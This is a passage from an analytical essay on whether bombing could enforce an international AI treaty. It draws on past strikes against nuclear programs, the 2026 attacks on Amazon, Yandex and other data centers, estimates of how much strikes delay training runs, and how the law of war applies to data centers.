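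Most of the attacks took place during wars already under way. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counted only two in peacetime, both by Israel against countries it had fought before: Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

In a 2009 version of their first study, Fuhrmann and Kreps also challenged the common belief that fear of retaliation or foreign condemnation deters attackers. Their finding does not show whether a government would risk attacking a nuclear power, because a target without nuclear weapons can retaliate only with missiles, artillery or terrorism. Fear of retaliation might also stop a government only after it has begun planning an attack.

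*Unfair fights* uses a mathematical model of bargaining between rivals to show that preventive conflict is more likely when the rising country starts out much weaker than its rival. The model predicts less conflict when the two are nearly equal, a situation that scholars long considered especially dangerous.

### How much delay attacks caused

In a second study, published in 2011, Fuhrmann and Kreps examined the results of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. They found evidence that the peacetime attacks delayed the target's program, though only modestly. Wartime attacks did worse, because the attackers missed or did not know where the important buildings were. In November 1943, for example, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a plant in Norway that supplied Germany's nuclear program. Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that this set production back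 by a few months.

The attacks that did cause delay came well before the target was close to a bomb. Such early attacks are also the hardest to justify in law, because the danger is not yet imminent. An AI coalition would have the same problem. A strike would be most effective while a cluster was still under construction, when the coalition could prove the least about what the owner meant to train there.

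### Attacks that governments rejected

**The Soviet Union, 1945–1950.** Prebeck's *Preventive Attack* notes that the US government considered a preventive attack on the Soviet Union while only the United States had atomic bombs. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, wanted the West to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic energy. He expected Soviet leaders to give in, but if they refused, he thought it better to fight before they had the bomb than after. He later denied having held this view, then admitted it in a 1959 television interview, explaining that a threat is useless if the person making it won't carry it out.

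Yudkowsky's argument for announcing airstrikes in advance is similar to Russell's. But Russell's depended on his belief that a worse war was coming, and the nuclear war he feared has not happened.

American planners also doubted that an attack would work. In May 1949 a military committee estimated that the planned atomic bombing of 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but would not stop the Red Army from overrunning Western Europe. Intelligence was also poor. That July, American analysts thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. President Truman publicly rejected preventive war in September 1950, after his navy secretary spoke in favor of it.

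**China, 1963–1964.** President Kennedy was deeply worried that China would build a bomb. Fuhrmann reports that his officials considered sending saboteurs from Taiwan and even using tactical nuclear weapons against Chinese plants. In July 1963 an American envoy sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting together, but Khrushchev was not interested. President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided in September 1964 that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation, and China tested one a month later. American analysts had expected the bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. A raid aimed at plutonium production could therefore have missed the plant that enriched the uranium.

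**North Korea, 1994.** After inspectors found irregularities at its nuclear plants, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. US Defense Secretary William Perry later said he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". But North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, and American commanders estimated that a war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean soldiers in its first three months, not counting civilians. The United States and North Korea reached a deal that October. It later collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

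North Korea was poor and had few allies, but that did not make it easy to attack. A small country could similarly protect a forbidden data center if it could do enough damage to a neighbor the coalition cared about.

In the 1980s, Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, then called it off at the last minute. Indian officials feared foreign condemnation, and Pakistan was considering attacks on Indian nuclear sites in return. In 1988 the two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992.

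All four targets acquired nuclear weapons, and none has used them in war. A government might conclude that it can usually live with a danger it once thought intolerable. If Yudkowsky is right, that lesson applies poorly to superintelligence, because deterrence restrains governments that want to survive, and he fears a system that no government controls.

### Syria in 2007

In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was building a reactor at al Kibar with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. According to Fuhrmann, Bush thought the raid would be easy but refused because an unannounced attack on a sovereign country would cause "severe blowback". Israel carried out the strike itself that September.

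Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and did not retaliate. Few leaders condemned Israel. Nobody has shown that Syria rebuilt the reactor, which makes this the most successful strike of its kind. But the reactor was an unusually easy target because Syria had only one essential building, depended on foreigners to construct it, and had not yet started it up.

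### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran was a much harder target. In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps predicted that bombing its nuclear program would probably not work, because the program was spread across many sites, some perhaps secret, and Iran had the experts to rebuild. They also thought an attack unlikely because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with Iran. Direct violence of that kind, a predictor of strikes in their model, came in April and October 2024, when Israel and Iran attacked each other. Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. The United States joined nine days later, and the fighting lasted 12 days in all.

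Iran developed most of the capability needed to build a nuclear bomb but stopped short of building one, partly to deter its enemies. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) finds that this strategy failed, and that Iran became less secure between 2023 and 2025 as its nuclear capability grew. Its enemies had a reason to attack before it built a weapon, and it still lacked the means to stop them.

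On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, in at least nine cities. *Experts React* (Grieco, Preble and colleagues, 2026) reports that Iran retaliated across the region within hours. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers. As the war continued, the United States increasingly attacked targets that served both civilians and the military, according to Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*. By late November, 23 American service members had died, and peace talks were making little progress.

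### What the bombing of Iran achieved

Estimates of how long the strikes set Iran back vary widely. A preliminary American intelligence assessment in June 2025 put the delay at a few months, according to Responsible Statecraft, while the Pentagon soon spoke of up to two years. Ephraim Asculai, who spent four decades at Israel's atomic energy commission, writes in *The threat from Isfahan* (Israel National News) that the strikes delayed Iran substantially, but he doubts that the damage will hold it back for more than another two or three years.

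Iran has so far rebuilt less than skeptics might have expected. In October 2026 the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that he saw no evidence that Iran had repaired the damaged nuclear facilities, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war*, citing CNN, reports that satellite images showed repair work in July at the Parchin military site and at Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near the enrichment plant at Natanz, but none at Natanz itself, Fordow or Isfahan. The threat of further bombing may be holding Iran back as much as the damage is, in which case the delay will last only as long as someone is ready to bomb again.

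The more serious problem is Iran's uranium. Before the 2025 strikes, the IAEA calculated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, containing about 265 kilograms of the isotope needed for a bomb. The agency's rule of thumb is 25 kilograms of that isotope per bomb, so the stockpile could make about ten bombs if enriched further. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) gives the same number. Nobody outside Iran can confirm where the uranium is, though Grossi thinks much of it is in tunnels at Isfahan.

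Inspectors might have learned more if the bombing had not driven them away. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but Israel attacked that day. According to Mediafax's *Mister în jurul unei instalații nucleare din Iran*, which cites Reuters, the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

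The IAEA (2025) told its board in November 2025 that inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites. After the second war began, they lost most of this access too. By mid-November 2026 they had recently visited only the Bushehr power plant, and the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted uranium to a weapons program, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The IAEA's board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September, the first such referral in 20 years. Iran may have obstructed inspectors for its own reasons, but the attacks gave it both an excuse and a real motive to hide its remaining sites.

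Iran began digging the tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain in 2020 and has not answered the IAEA's requests to visit. Analysts cannot tell from satellite images whether the site contains centrifuges. On 26 November 2026 President Trump named it as the place he would hit if the bombing resumed, while admitting that the United States had seen no real activity there (La Nouvelle Tribune's *Trump désigne Pickaxe Mountain comme cible en cas de reprise des frappes* (2026)). A coalition could easily treat a guarded building full of unidentified computers the same way.

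The legal response in 2025 was weaker than after Osirak. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defense with Israel. Russia and China condemned the attacks, while the G7 group of rich democracies affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. The Council did not condemn the attacks. The United States had voted to condemn Israel in 1981, but in 2025 it had taken part in the bombing and could veto any resolution condemning it.

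### Were strong countries spared because they seemed less dangerous?

Governments may have chosen not to strike the Soviet Union, China and North Korea because they thought those countries would behave responsibly with nuclear weapons, rather than because those countries were strong. The table compares what attackers and would-be attackers feared with how the target could retaliate.

| Target | What worried the other side | What the target could do in return | Outcome |
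|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–1950 | Its main enemy would get the bomb | Overrun Western Europe | No attack |
| China, 1963–1964 | A hostile revolutionary government would become bolder | Start a large war in Asia | No attack |
| North Korea, 1994 | It might use bombs or sell them | Shell Seoul | No attack |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel feared a second Holocaust | Very little, while it was fighting Iran | Attacked |
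| Syria, 2007 | A country that had often fought Israel would get the bomb | Fire missiles, then probably lose a war | Attacked |
| Iran, 2025–2026 | A country that armed Israel's enemies would get the bomb | Fire missiles and close the Strait of Hormuz | Attacked twice |

American officials thought the Soviet Union was dangerous, and Perry thought North Korea dangerous enough to risk a war. The Chinese case is less clear. Kennedy expected a bomb to make China's government more aggressive, but a State Department study in 1964 concluded that it would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. That conclusion may have been right, but officials who can't attack without serious risk have good reason to persuade themselves that they don't need to.

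Perceived danger explains why some countries were never considered as targets. Fuhrmann notes that Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants partly because the two countries had fought no major war. He also finds it unthinkable that the United States would have bombed British nuclear facilities in the early 1950s. In his survey, every strike on a country without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy, although four democracies, Australia, Britain, France and India, had also built nuclear weapons or considered it.

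Governments therefore seem to consider attacking states they see as dangerous, and to decide whether to go ahead partly based on the harm they expect to suffer. The case of Iran shows that missiles and a threat to oil supplies may not be enough to deter the United States. Nuclear weapons have protected states much better, though there are too few cases to measure how much better.

Allies would also be a problem for an AI treaty. Governments worry about a rival's nuclear weapons because the rival might use them against them, and they can usually trust a friendly country not to attack. An uncontrollable AI would be just as deadly if a friendly democracy built it. If a coalition chose its targets the way states have in nuclear cases, it would tolerate dangerous AI projects in friendly countries as well as powerful ones.

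### Where the computers are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity, estimated in May 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China about 15 percent. These figures are rough because they came from the clusters Epoch AI had identified, which it thought made up only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total. The Gulf states have also been building large data centers since then.

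On those numbers, nuclear-armed rivals had nine-tenths of the capacity. Much of the rest was in Europe, Japan and other places that the United States has promised to defend. A coalition could bomb the remainder at fairly low risk, but doing so would barely affect AI development while American and Chinese companies continued to train larger models. Until those two countries agreed to stop, armed enforcement would mainly reach the countries that contributed least to AI development.

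MIRI replies that its coalition would include both countries from early on, leaving only weak holdouts without new chips. This is a good reply, and it makes the weak holdouts the countries that matter. Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and a holdout has 1 percent of them, or 200,000. At the rate of the hidden site discussed earlier, it could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks. That would be a minor project today, but if everyone else had stopped, it could be the most dangerous one in the world, and force against a weak country would then serve a real purpose.

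A US-Chinese coalition could use force to extend a ban to other countries, but only while the United States and China kept their own promises. Neither could safely bomb the other into compliance, so keeping the ban in place would require inspections, chip locks and a shared belief that the danger was real.

Sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear program, and sabotage and bombing have only delayed Iran's, though MIRI offers both countries as good examples of how the world can treat those that pursue forbidden technology. Other countries could survive these partial failures to stop nuclear programs, but the consequences could be much worse if a coalition struck one data center and missed a second. The surviving project would be dangerous, and MIRI warns that countries with their own chips might leave the treaty and join the race if they doubted that anyone could stop the holdout.

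A coalition of the two strongest powers could often get its way without bombing anyone, which would give it an advantage over any individual attacker. In the 1970s the United States made South Korea and Taiwan give up secret nuclear weapons work by threatening to withdraw its support. China has similar influence over some of its neighbors. But a great power has to be willing to use that influence against its friends. Khrushchev refused when Kennedy sought Soviet help against China in 1963, even though the Soviet and Chinese governments were already quarreling bitterly.

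## How easily can a data center be put out of action?

Before 2026, people who argued about bombing data centers had to reason mainly from attacks on nuclear reactors. Then in March Iran hit several of Amazon's data centers, and in the autumn Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's. The United States and Israel also reportedly hit some in Tehran. None of these governments was enforcing a limit on AI. Their attacks suggest that shutting down a data center is fairly easy, but stopping the AI work done there is much harder.

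### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other organizations. Before sunrise on 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The drones were Shaheds, which fly into their targets and explode. This account comes from *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by RUSI, a London defense institute.

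RUSI thinks Iran very likely aimed at the Emirati sites, since its drones could easily hit such large buildings. Iran's intention in Bahrain is less clear. AWS described a strike close to its building, but an Iranian news agency claimed that Iran had deliberately targeted the site to learn how it supported enemy forces, as Kahn reported in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026).

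The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from firefighting ruined more equipment. AWS groups its data centers into availability zones, which are far enough apart that a fire or power cut in one should not affect the others. According to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*, the drones badly impaired two of the three zones in the UAE. Banks, payment companies and the taxi and delivery app Careem all had outages. Press accounts mention no deaths or injuries at the sites. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, and the whole Bahrain region went offline.

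On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in its Bahrain region or only in one of the Emirati zones. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that most customers had already moved elsewhere, many of them using backups. AWS was still repairing the other two Emirati zones and promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027.

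AWS said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its system of zones could withstand. Engineers can reasonably assume that accidents will rarely disable two zones at once, but an attacker can choose to hit both.

### Strikes in Tehran and Ukraine

Much less is known about the strikes in Tehran. SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights group, cites civil society reports that American and Israeli forces hit at least two data centers there, one of them reportedly linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It does not say what weapons they used, whether anyone died or how long the sites were out of action.

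Russia damaged at least six Ukrainian data centers in September, and some had to suspend operations, according to *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026). A strike on 23 September cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. Antoniuk does not identify the weapons or mention casualties at the data centers.

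Russia's defense ministry claimed that the sites carried military communications or processed intelligence. It has continued to announce such attacks. In November it said that drones had hit the server rooms of MKM Telecom, according to Kommersant's *«Герани» поразили дата-центр и объекты энергетики на Украине*. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) reports the latest claim, of a drone strike on a data center in Dnipro on the night of 2 December. Russia has not disclosed the damage, and both accounts rest on its word.

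### Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers

Between 8 and 18 October, Ukrainian drones hit five data centers: three belonging to Yandex, often called Russia's Google; one to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank; and one to VK, which owns the country's largest social network. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, described the attacks as retaliation.

| Date | Site | Damage | Effect on services | Casualties |
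|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Yandex, Sasovo | Fire and shutdown | Yandex's network connectivity fell to about 70% of normal | None |
| 9 October | Yandex, Kaluga | Several modules disabled | More outages | Nine people injured in the city, but no Yandex staff |
| 11 October | Yandex, Vladimir | Complete shutdown | Outages across Yandex's services | None reported |
| 14 October | Sberbank, Balakovo | Apparent damage to an unfinished building | None, according to Sberbank | One person killed in the city |
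| 18 October | VK, near St. Petersburg | Disputed | VK's connectivity fell to 56% of normal, though VK said its services were unaffected | At least one person killed in that night's attacks |

The Sasovo figure comes from the monitoring group NetBlocks, as Antoniuk reported in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (2026). Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026) quotes Yandex's description of the damage at Kaluga.

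Yandex runs taxis, maps, email, food delivery and payments, and it rents computing power to about 64,000 cloud customers. The strikes disrupted all of these services, as well as the websites of Russian Railways and the mobile operator MegaFon, which relied on the Sasovo site.

Many services came back quickly. Xinhua's *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026) reports that access to search, maps and taxis was already returning on the day of the Vladimir strike. By 30 October, Yandex said the main functions of all its services were working (*После атак на дата-центры «Яндекс» восстановил все сервисы* (2026)). On 10 November, the company announced that it had recovered about 97 percent of the affected cloud customers' data and permanently lost the rest. Customers who had turned on automatic backups lost no data (The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud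 Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026)).

Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike a Russian bank's data center for the first time* (2026) gives an estimate of up to six months for rebuilding and re-equipping Yandex's data centers, provided there are no more attacks. Experts cited in Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) thought restoration could take months or years.

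The damage to VK is the most disputed. Fire Point, the Ukrainian company that made the drones, claims they seriously damaged a site with more than 20,000 servers, according to Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike VK data center in Russia’s Leningrad region* (2026). VK has confirmed only that drones attacked the site. The attack also hit a nearby electrical substation, and Cybernews' *Ukrainian drones hit VK data center and Ozon warehouse near St. Petersburg* notes that this may have caused the outages instead. About 20,000 people in the region lost power that night.

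The Sberbank site had no customers to disconnect because it isn't due to open, with Russia's biggest supercomputer, until 2027. But the drones killed someone and damaged several apartment buildings in Balakovo, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026). The site is also next to a nuclear power plant, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia’s biggest data centre* (2026). Large data centers need so much electricity that developers have good reason to build them near power stations, where a stray missile or drone is more dangerous.

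### Why data centers are hard to protect

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, data centers are vulnerable because they are large, they cannot move, and their systems depend on each other. Data centers have averaged about 100,000 square feet, somewhat more than a soccer field, and those built for AI can be far larger. The planned Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates would have covered ten square miles.

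Servers also need electricity and cooling. Much of the power and cooling equipment is outdoors, so an attack can shut down a data center without damaging the computers. This makes a temporary shutdown easier, but the chips, which are the hardest part to replace, may still work.

Air defenses help, but they have to stop nearly everything. Russia claimed to have shot down 1,015 drones on the night of the attack on VK, but others got through. If 1,000 drones attack and the defenders stop 98 percent, 20 get through. The same defenses would also have to cover oil depots, airfields and cities, so a government may not have enough for its data centers.

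Ukraine's digital minister said in September that the country was moving digital infrastructure underground. Burying servers protects them well, but a large AI data center would still need power lines from the surface and a way to release a lot of heat. It would also be expensive to bury.

Companies can spread their computers over more sites. Yandex has opened a new cloud site at an undisclosed location and plans more. Some Russian companies are looking at data centers in Kazakhstan, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*. BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*, citing Reuters, reports that the Emirati government is considering scattering the Stargate campus across the country, putting some of it underground, using blast-resistant concrete and installing interceptors.

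Cloud services are easier to spread across many sites than AI training is. A cloud company handles millions of separate tasks that it can run almost anywhere. The chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, so long distances between them can slow the work. Better training methods are reducing this slowdown, which is why MIRI wants to restrict research on them.

These defenses would make an AI treaty harder to verify. After the attacks of 2026, a government has an innocent reason to bury its data centers, split them up and keep their locations secret. Inspectors would see the same behavior from a government that was hiding a forbidden training run.

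### What happened to Yandex's supercomputers

Yandex trains its AI models on three supercomputers, two at Sasovo and one at Vladimir. After the drone strikes, the Russian outlet T-Invariant suggested all three might be out of service, according to UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*. The Council on Foreign Relations expected the attacks to set back Russian AI because the machines use Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia cannot easily replace under sanctions.

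In late October, Yandex said that the supercomputers were undamaged and that it had moved them to new sites, where they would go on training language models (UA.News' *Yandex has hidden its supercomputers following drone attacks*). Yandex has an interest in saying so, and CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026) notes that it did not say when the machines would start working again. Yandex may still have lost weeks or months of training because of the strikes.

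If the claim is true, the attacks interrupted taxis, payments and email for millions of people without destroying the machines that would matter most under an AI treaty. They also made those machines harder to find, because chips can be moved out of a data center.

These supercomputers are small by current standards. Judging by their combined peak speed, they contain about 3,600 A100s, or roughly 1,200 H100-equivalents. At the rate used earlier for a hidden site, they could still reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ban threshold in MIRI's treaty in about 24 days. If a coalition bombed a cluster of this size but missed the chips, it would then have to search for them.

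### Why an AI project can survive the loss of a building

Even if a strike destroys every chip on the site, the developer may still have four things:

- **Copies of the model.** Developers regularly save a training run so that they can resume it after a fault. For a model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, a full saved copy takes up about 14 terabytes and fits on one large hard drive.
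- **Methods.** The code, the training data and the results of past experiments can all be stored elsewhere.
- **Staff.** Data centers need few people on site, and the researchers usually work in another building. Yandex reported no injuries among its employees at Kaluga.
- **Other computers.** A developer may own a second site or rent one. Within days of the first strike, Yandex had arranged for its customers to move to three rival cloud companies. One of them belonged to VK, whose own data center came under attack the following week.

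Of these, outsiders could easily take away only the other computers. A coalition that controlled the supply of chips could forbid companies to rent computing capacity to the offender, but it could do little about a hard drive in a safe.

### How long would a strike delay a training run?

Suppose a developer plans a 90-day training run across two equal sites, and an attack destroys one of them on day 45, when half the work is done. The developer loads a saved copy of the model at the surviving site and continues at half speed. The remaining 45 days of work take 90 days, so the run ends on day 135 instead of day 90.

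If the developer rents enough replacement computing after 10 days, the surviving site completes 5 days' worth of work in the meantime. The remaining 40 days' worth then runs at full speed, and the run ends on day 95. In general, the delay is half the time it takes to find a replacement.

| What the developer has after day 45 | The run ends on | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Both sites (no attack) | Day 90 | None |
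| One site, and a rented replacement after 10 days | Day 95 | 5 days |
| One site, and a rented replacement after 30 days | Day 105 | 15 days |
| One site and no replacement | Day 135 | 45 days |
| One site, but no saved copy of the model | Day 225 | 135 days |
| Neither site, until it rebuilds both after 180 days | Day 270 | 180 days |

These figures exclude the loss of the few hours of work done since the last save, and they are based on the assumption that the two sites can share a run without losing speed. The 180 days in the last row match the upper estimate for rebuilding Yandex's data centers. The case in the fifth row is unlikely for a careful developer, but Yandex and AWS both had customers who kept their data in only one place.

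As with the attacks on nuclear programs, an early strike causes the longest delay. If nobody can replace the lost site, a strike on day 10 delays the run by 80 days, while one on day 80 delays it by 10.

Lost chips are much easier to replace quickly for a small training run than for a large one. A developer who needed 32,000 H100s for a 10²⁶ FLOP run and lost half of them would have to find 16,000 more, close enough together to work as one machine. Few companies could rent out that many at short notice, even without an embargo. The 45-day delay is therefore more realistic than the 5-day delay for the largest projects, and a country cut off from new chips might never make up the loss.

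### Disrupting a service or stopping a project

An attack on a cloud service immediately prevents customers from paying, travelling or reaching their files. The public may not notice an attack on a training run, and its success depends on how long it delays the developer from finishing, or whether it prevents the developer from finishing at all. Outage reports measure only the disruption to services.

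Claims about Russian internet bots show how misleading such measures can be. Zelensky suggested that the Yandex strikes had reduced bot activity on social media, but the internet company Cloudflare found that almost all the traffic missing from Yandex's search network had come from ordinary robots that index web pages (24 Chasa's *"Яндекс" загубила безвъзвратно 3% от облачните си данни след атаките*).

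The distinction also affects the harm to civilians. A site used only to train AI could close without cutting off anyone's bank account. But companies often train AI and run other services in the same buildings, as Yandex did at two of the three sites, so a coalition could not assume it would hit only the AI project. This mixed use also makes it harder to judge whether an attack is lawful.

A determined coalition could probably do more damage to a single building than the attacks of 2026 did. A typical Shahed carries about 50 kilograms of explosive, whereas the bombs that Israel dropped on Osirak weighed about 900 kilograms each. A powerful air force could destroy the server halls as well as the equipment that cools them. It would still need to know where the developer kept its other chips and be willing to bomb again if it had missed any.

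## When may a data center lawfully be attacked?

The law of war permits attacking an object only if it is a military objective. A commercial cloud site that an army rents can be one, but a site where a company trains a dangerous model in peacetime probably is not. This is a serious legal obstacle to enforcing AI limits by bombing.

Most of the rules are in *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. China, Russia and Ukraine have joined the treaty. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, but similar rules bind them as customary law.

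The law of war applies from the moment one state attacks another, even if they were at peace the day before. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Iran started new armed conflicts with the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain when it bombarded them. A coalition enforcing an AI treaty would likewise have to obey that law from its first strike.

### The two-part test

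Under Article 52 of the protocol, every object is civilian unless it is a military objective. There is nothing in between. To be a military objective, an object must pass both parts of a test:

1. Its "nature, location, purpose or use" makes an effective contribution to military action.
2. Destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

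A tank depot passes the first part of the test by its nature. A commercial data center usually passes or fails based on its current use or its purpose, meaning its intended future use. A site that stores military intelligence or runs software for choosing targets makes an effective contribution to military action, but one that holds only park rangers' personnel files does not, even if the rangers work for the US Army Corps of Engineers.

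Just Security considers the first part fairly easy to meet in a war, so whether an attack is lawful depends largely on the second, military advantage. The advantage need not be immediate, but it must be more than a possibility, and backups elsewhere do not remove it. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, holds that attackers must assess the advantage without regard to backups. Just Security agrees that the advantage remains, but thinks it is smaller if the enemy can easily recover the data, which matters when the attacker weighs the advantage against harm to civilians.

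Some of the justifications that governments offered in 2026 fail this test. Iran said it attacked the Amazon sites to learn how they supported enemy forces, but an attacker has to establish that support before it attacks. An Iranian outlet linked to the Revolutionary Guards later listed American firms as legitimate targets. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) points out that American ownership does not make a company a lawful target. A contract with the Pentagon does not either, unless the site itself serves the military or is going to. Ukraine's stated reason, retaliation, would not justify its attacks if the Russian sites were civilian, because Article 52 forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Russia's claim about military communications does address whether its target had a military use, as the test requires.

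An attacker also has to judge each site separately. The ICRC's *Championing IHL Compliance in Contemporary Armed Conflict* (2024) rejects the argument that a whole category of civilian infrastructure can count as a target because it may offer a military advantage. On that view, a treaty could not make all clusters above a certain size lawful targets by listing them.

### When the attacker is unsure

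If an attacker doubts whether a normally civilian object is helping military action, Article 52 requires it to presume that the object is not. The United States long resisted this rule. In the 2015 edition of its law of war manual, the Pentagon denied that customary law contained any such presumption, according to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*. The Pentagon worried that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and encourage defenders to mix their forces with civilians, according to a second Lieber Institute commentary. In 2023 it revised the manual to tell commanders to presume that an object is protected unless their information indicates otherwise.

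An attacker does not have to be certain that a data center is a lawful target. How sure it must be depends partly on the target's value and on how many civilians would suffer if the attacker were wrong. No public evidence shows that any military was using the Amazon sites. The United States normally requires cloud contractors to keep its data on American soil or American bases. According to Just Security, any military using the sites was more likely to be running AI there than storing files, because AI responds faster when the computers are close to the fighting. If the sites had no military use and were not almost certain to get one, the strikes were unlawful.

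In AI enforcement, the presumption applies only to doubt about whether the building is civilian. An attacker might be certain that a model was dangerous and still have to apply the presumption.

### Weighing the harm to civilians

The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack on a military objective if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Compliance depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand. The rule contains no formula for comparing a military gain, such as destroying a command system, with civilian deaths.

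How much civilian harm an attacker can justify depends on the size of the advantage. In the earlier example, the developer found replacement computing within ten days, and the strike delayed the training run by only five days. An attacker could justify much less civilian harm for that delay than for destroying the only machines on which an army could run its targeting software.

Article 57 also requires attackers to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target and choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm. They must call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the civilian harm would be excessive. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. They must also warn civilians unless circumstances do not permit it.

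An hour's warning would give the night staff time to leave. A coalition might refuse to give one on the grounds that the developer would use the time to rescue the model, but that would often be a weak excuse, since a careful developer already has a copy elsewhere and nobody can move thousands of chips in an hour. A better reason to withhold the warning is that it would also alert the air defenses.

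### Buildings that serve soldiers and civilians

When an army rents part of a commercial data center, the building is a dual-use object. Most lawyers accept that the whole building then becomes a military objective. They disagree about whether the attacker must count the damage to its civilian parts.

The United States and Israel hold that an attacker need not weigh damage to the parts of a data center that the military does not use, at least where nobody could hit one part without damaging the rest. The ICRC disagrees. If an army uses 200 of the 10,000 servers in a building, the American and Israeli view allows the attacker to ignore the loss of the other 9,800, while the ICRC's view requires it to weigh that loss and look for a narrower method, such as a cyber operation against the 200.

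| Expected harm | United States and Israel | ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian servers in the same building | Does not count | Counts |
| Injuries to civilian staff | Counts | Counts |
| Damage to neighboring homes | Counts | Counts |
| Deaths because a hospital loses its systems | Counts if foreseeable | Counts if foreseeable |
| Customers who cannot reach their bank for a day | Does not count | Does not count |

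Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, take a stricter position than either. They think the law generally prohibits attacks on data centers, and that Iran's strikes were probably war crimes. Even if an army was using the sites, they argue, bombing them could be indiscriminate, because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers. This goes too far as a general rule. An indiscriminate attack is usually one that the attacker does not or cannot aim at a specific military objective, and a bomb can be aimed at a building. They are more convincing when they say that an attacker with a more precise method should use it, and that public services such as water and electricity may depend on the same computers.

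Under Article 58, states must also keep their own civilians and civilian objects away from military objectives, as far as feasible. Moffet and Travers compare an army that uses a shared data center to one that puts a munitions factory in a residential area. South Korea built a separate data center for its military, and when North Korean hackers attacked it in 2017, civilian services were unaffected.

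In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues propose keeping AI chips apart from other computers so that inspectors can check them more easily. As a side effect, a strike on such a site might be less likely to take a hospital offline. But they consider the separation optional and might drop it if it proved too inconvenient.

### Lost data and indirect harm

The 2026 attacks mostly harmed services and data, which the law of war covers poorly. An attacker must consider indirect harm if it is foreseeable and physical. If a hospital's systems fail and patients die, those deaths count. Losing access to a bank account is an inconvenience, which does not count unless it leads to something like severe hunger. Between these cases, lawyers disagree about whether an attacker must count a system failure that causes no physical damage.

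The attacker may also not know which services an attack would cut off, because cloud companies rarely reveal what runs in which building. This makes it easy to underestimate the harm by mistake and even easier to understate it deliberately.

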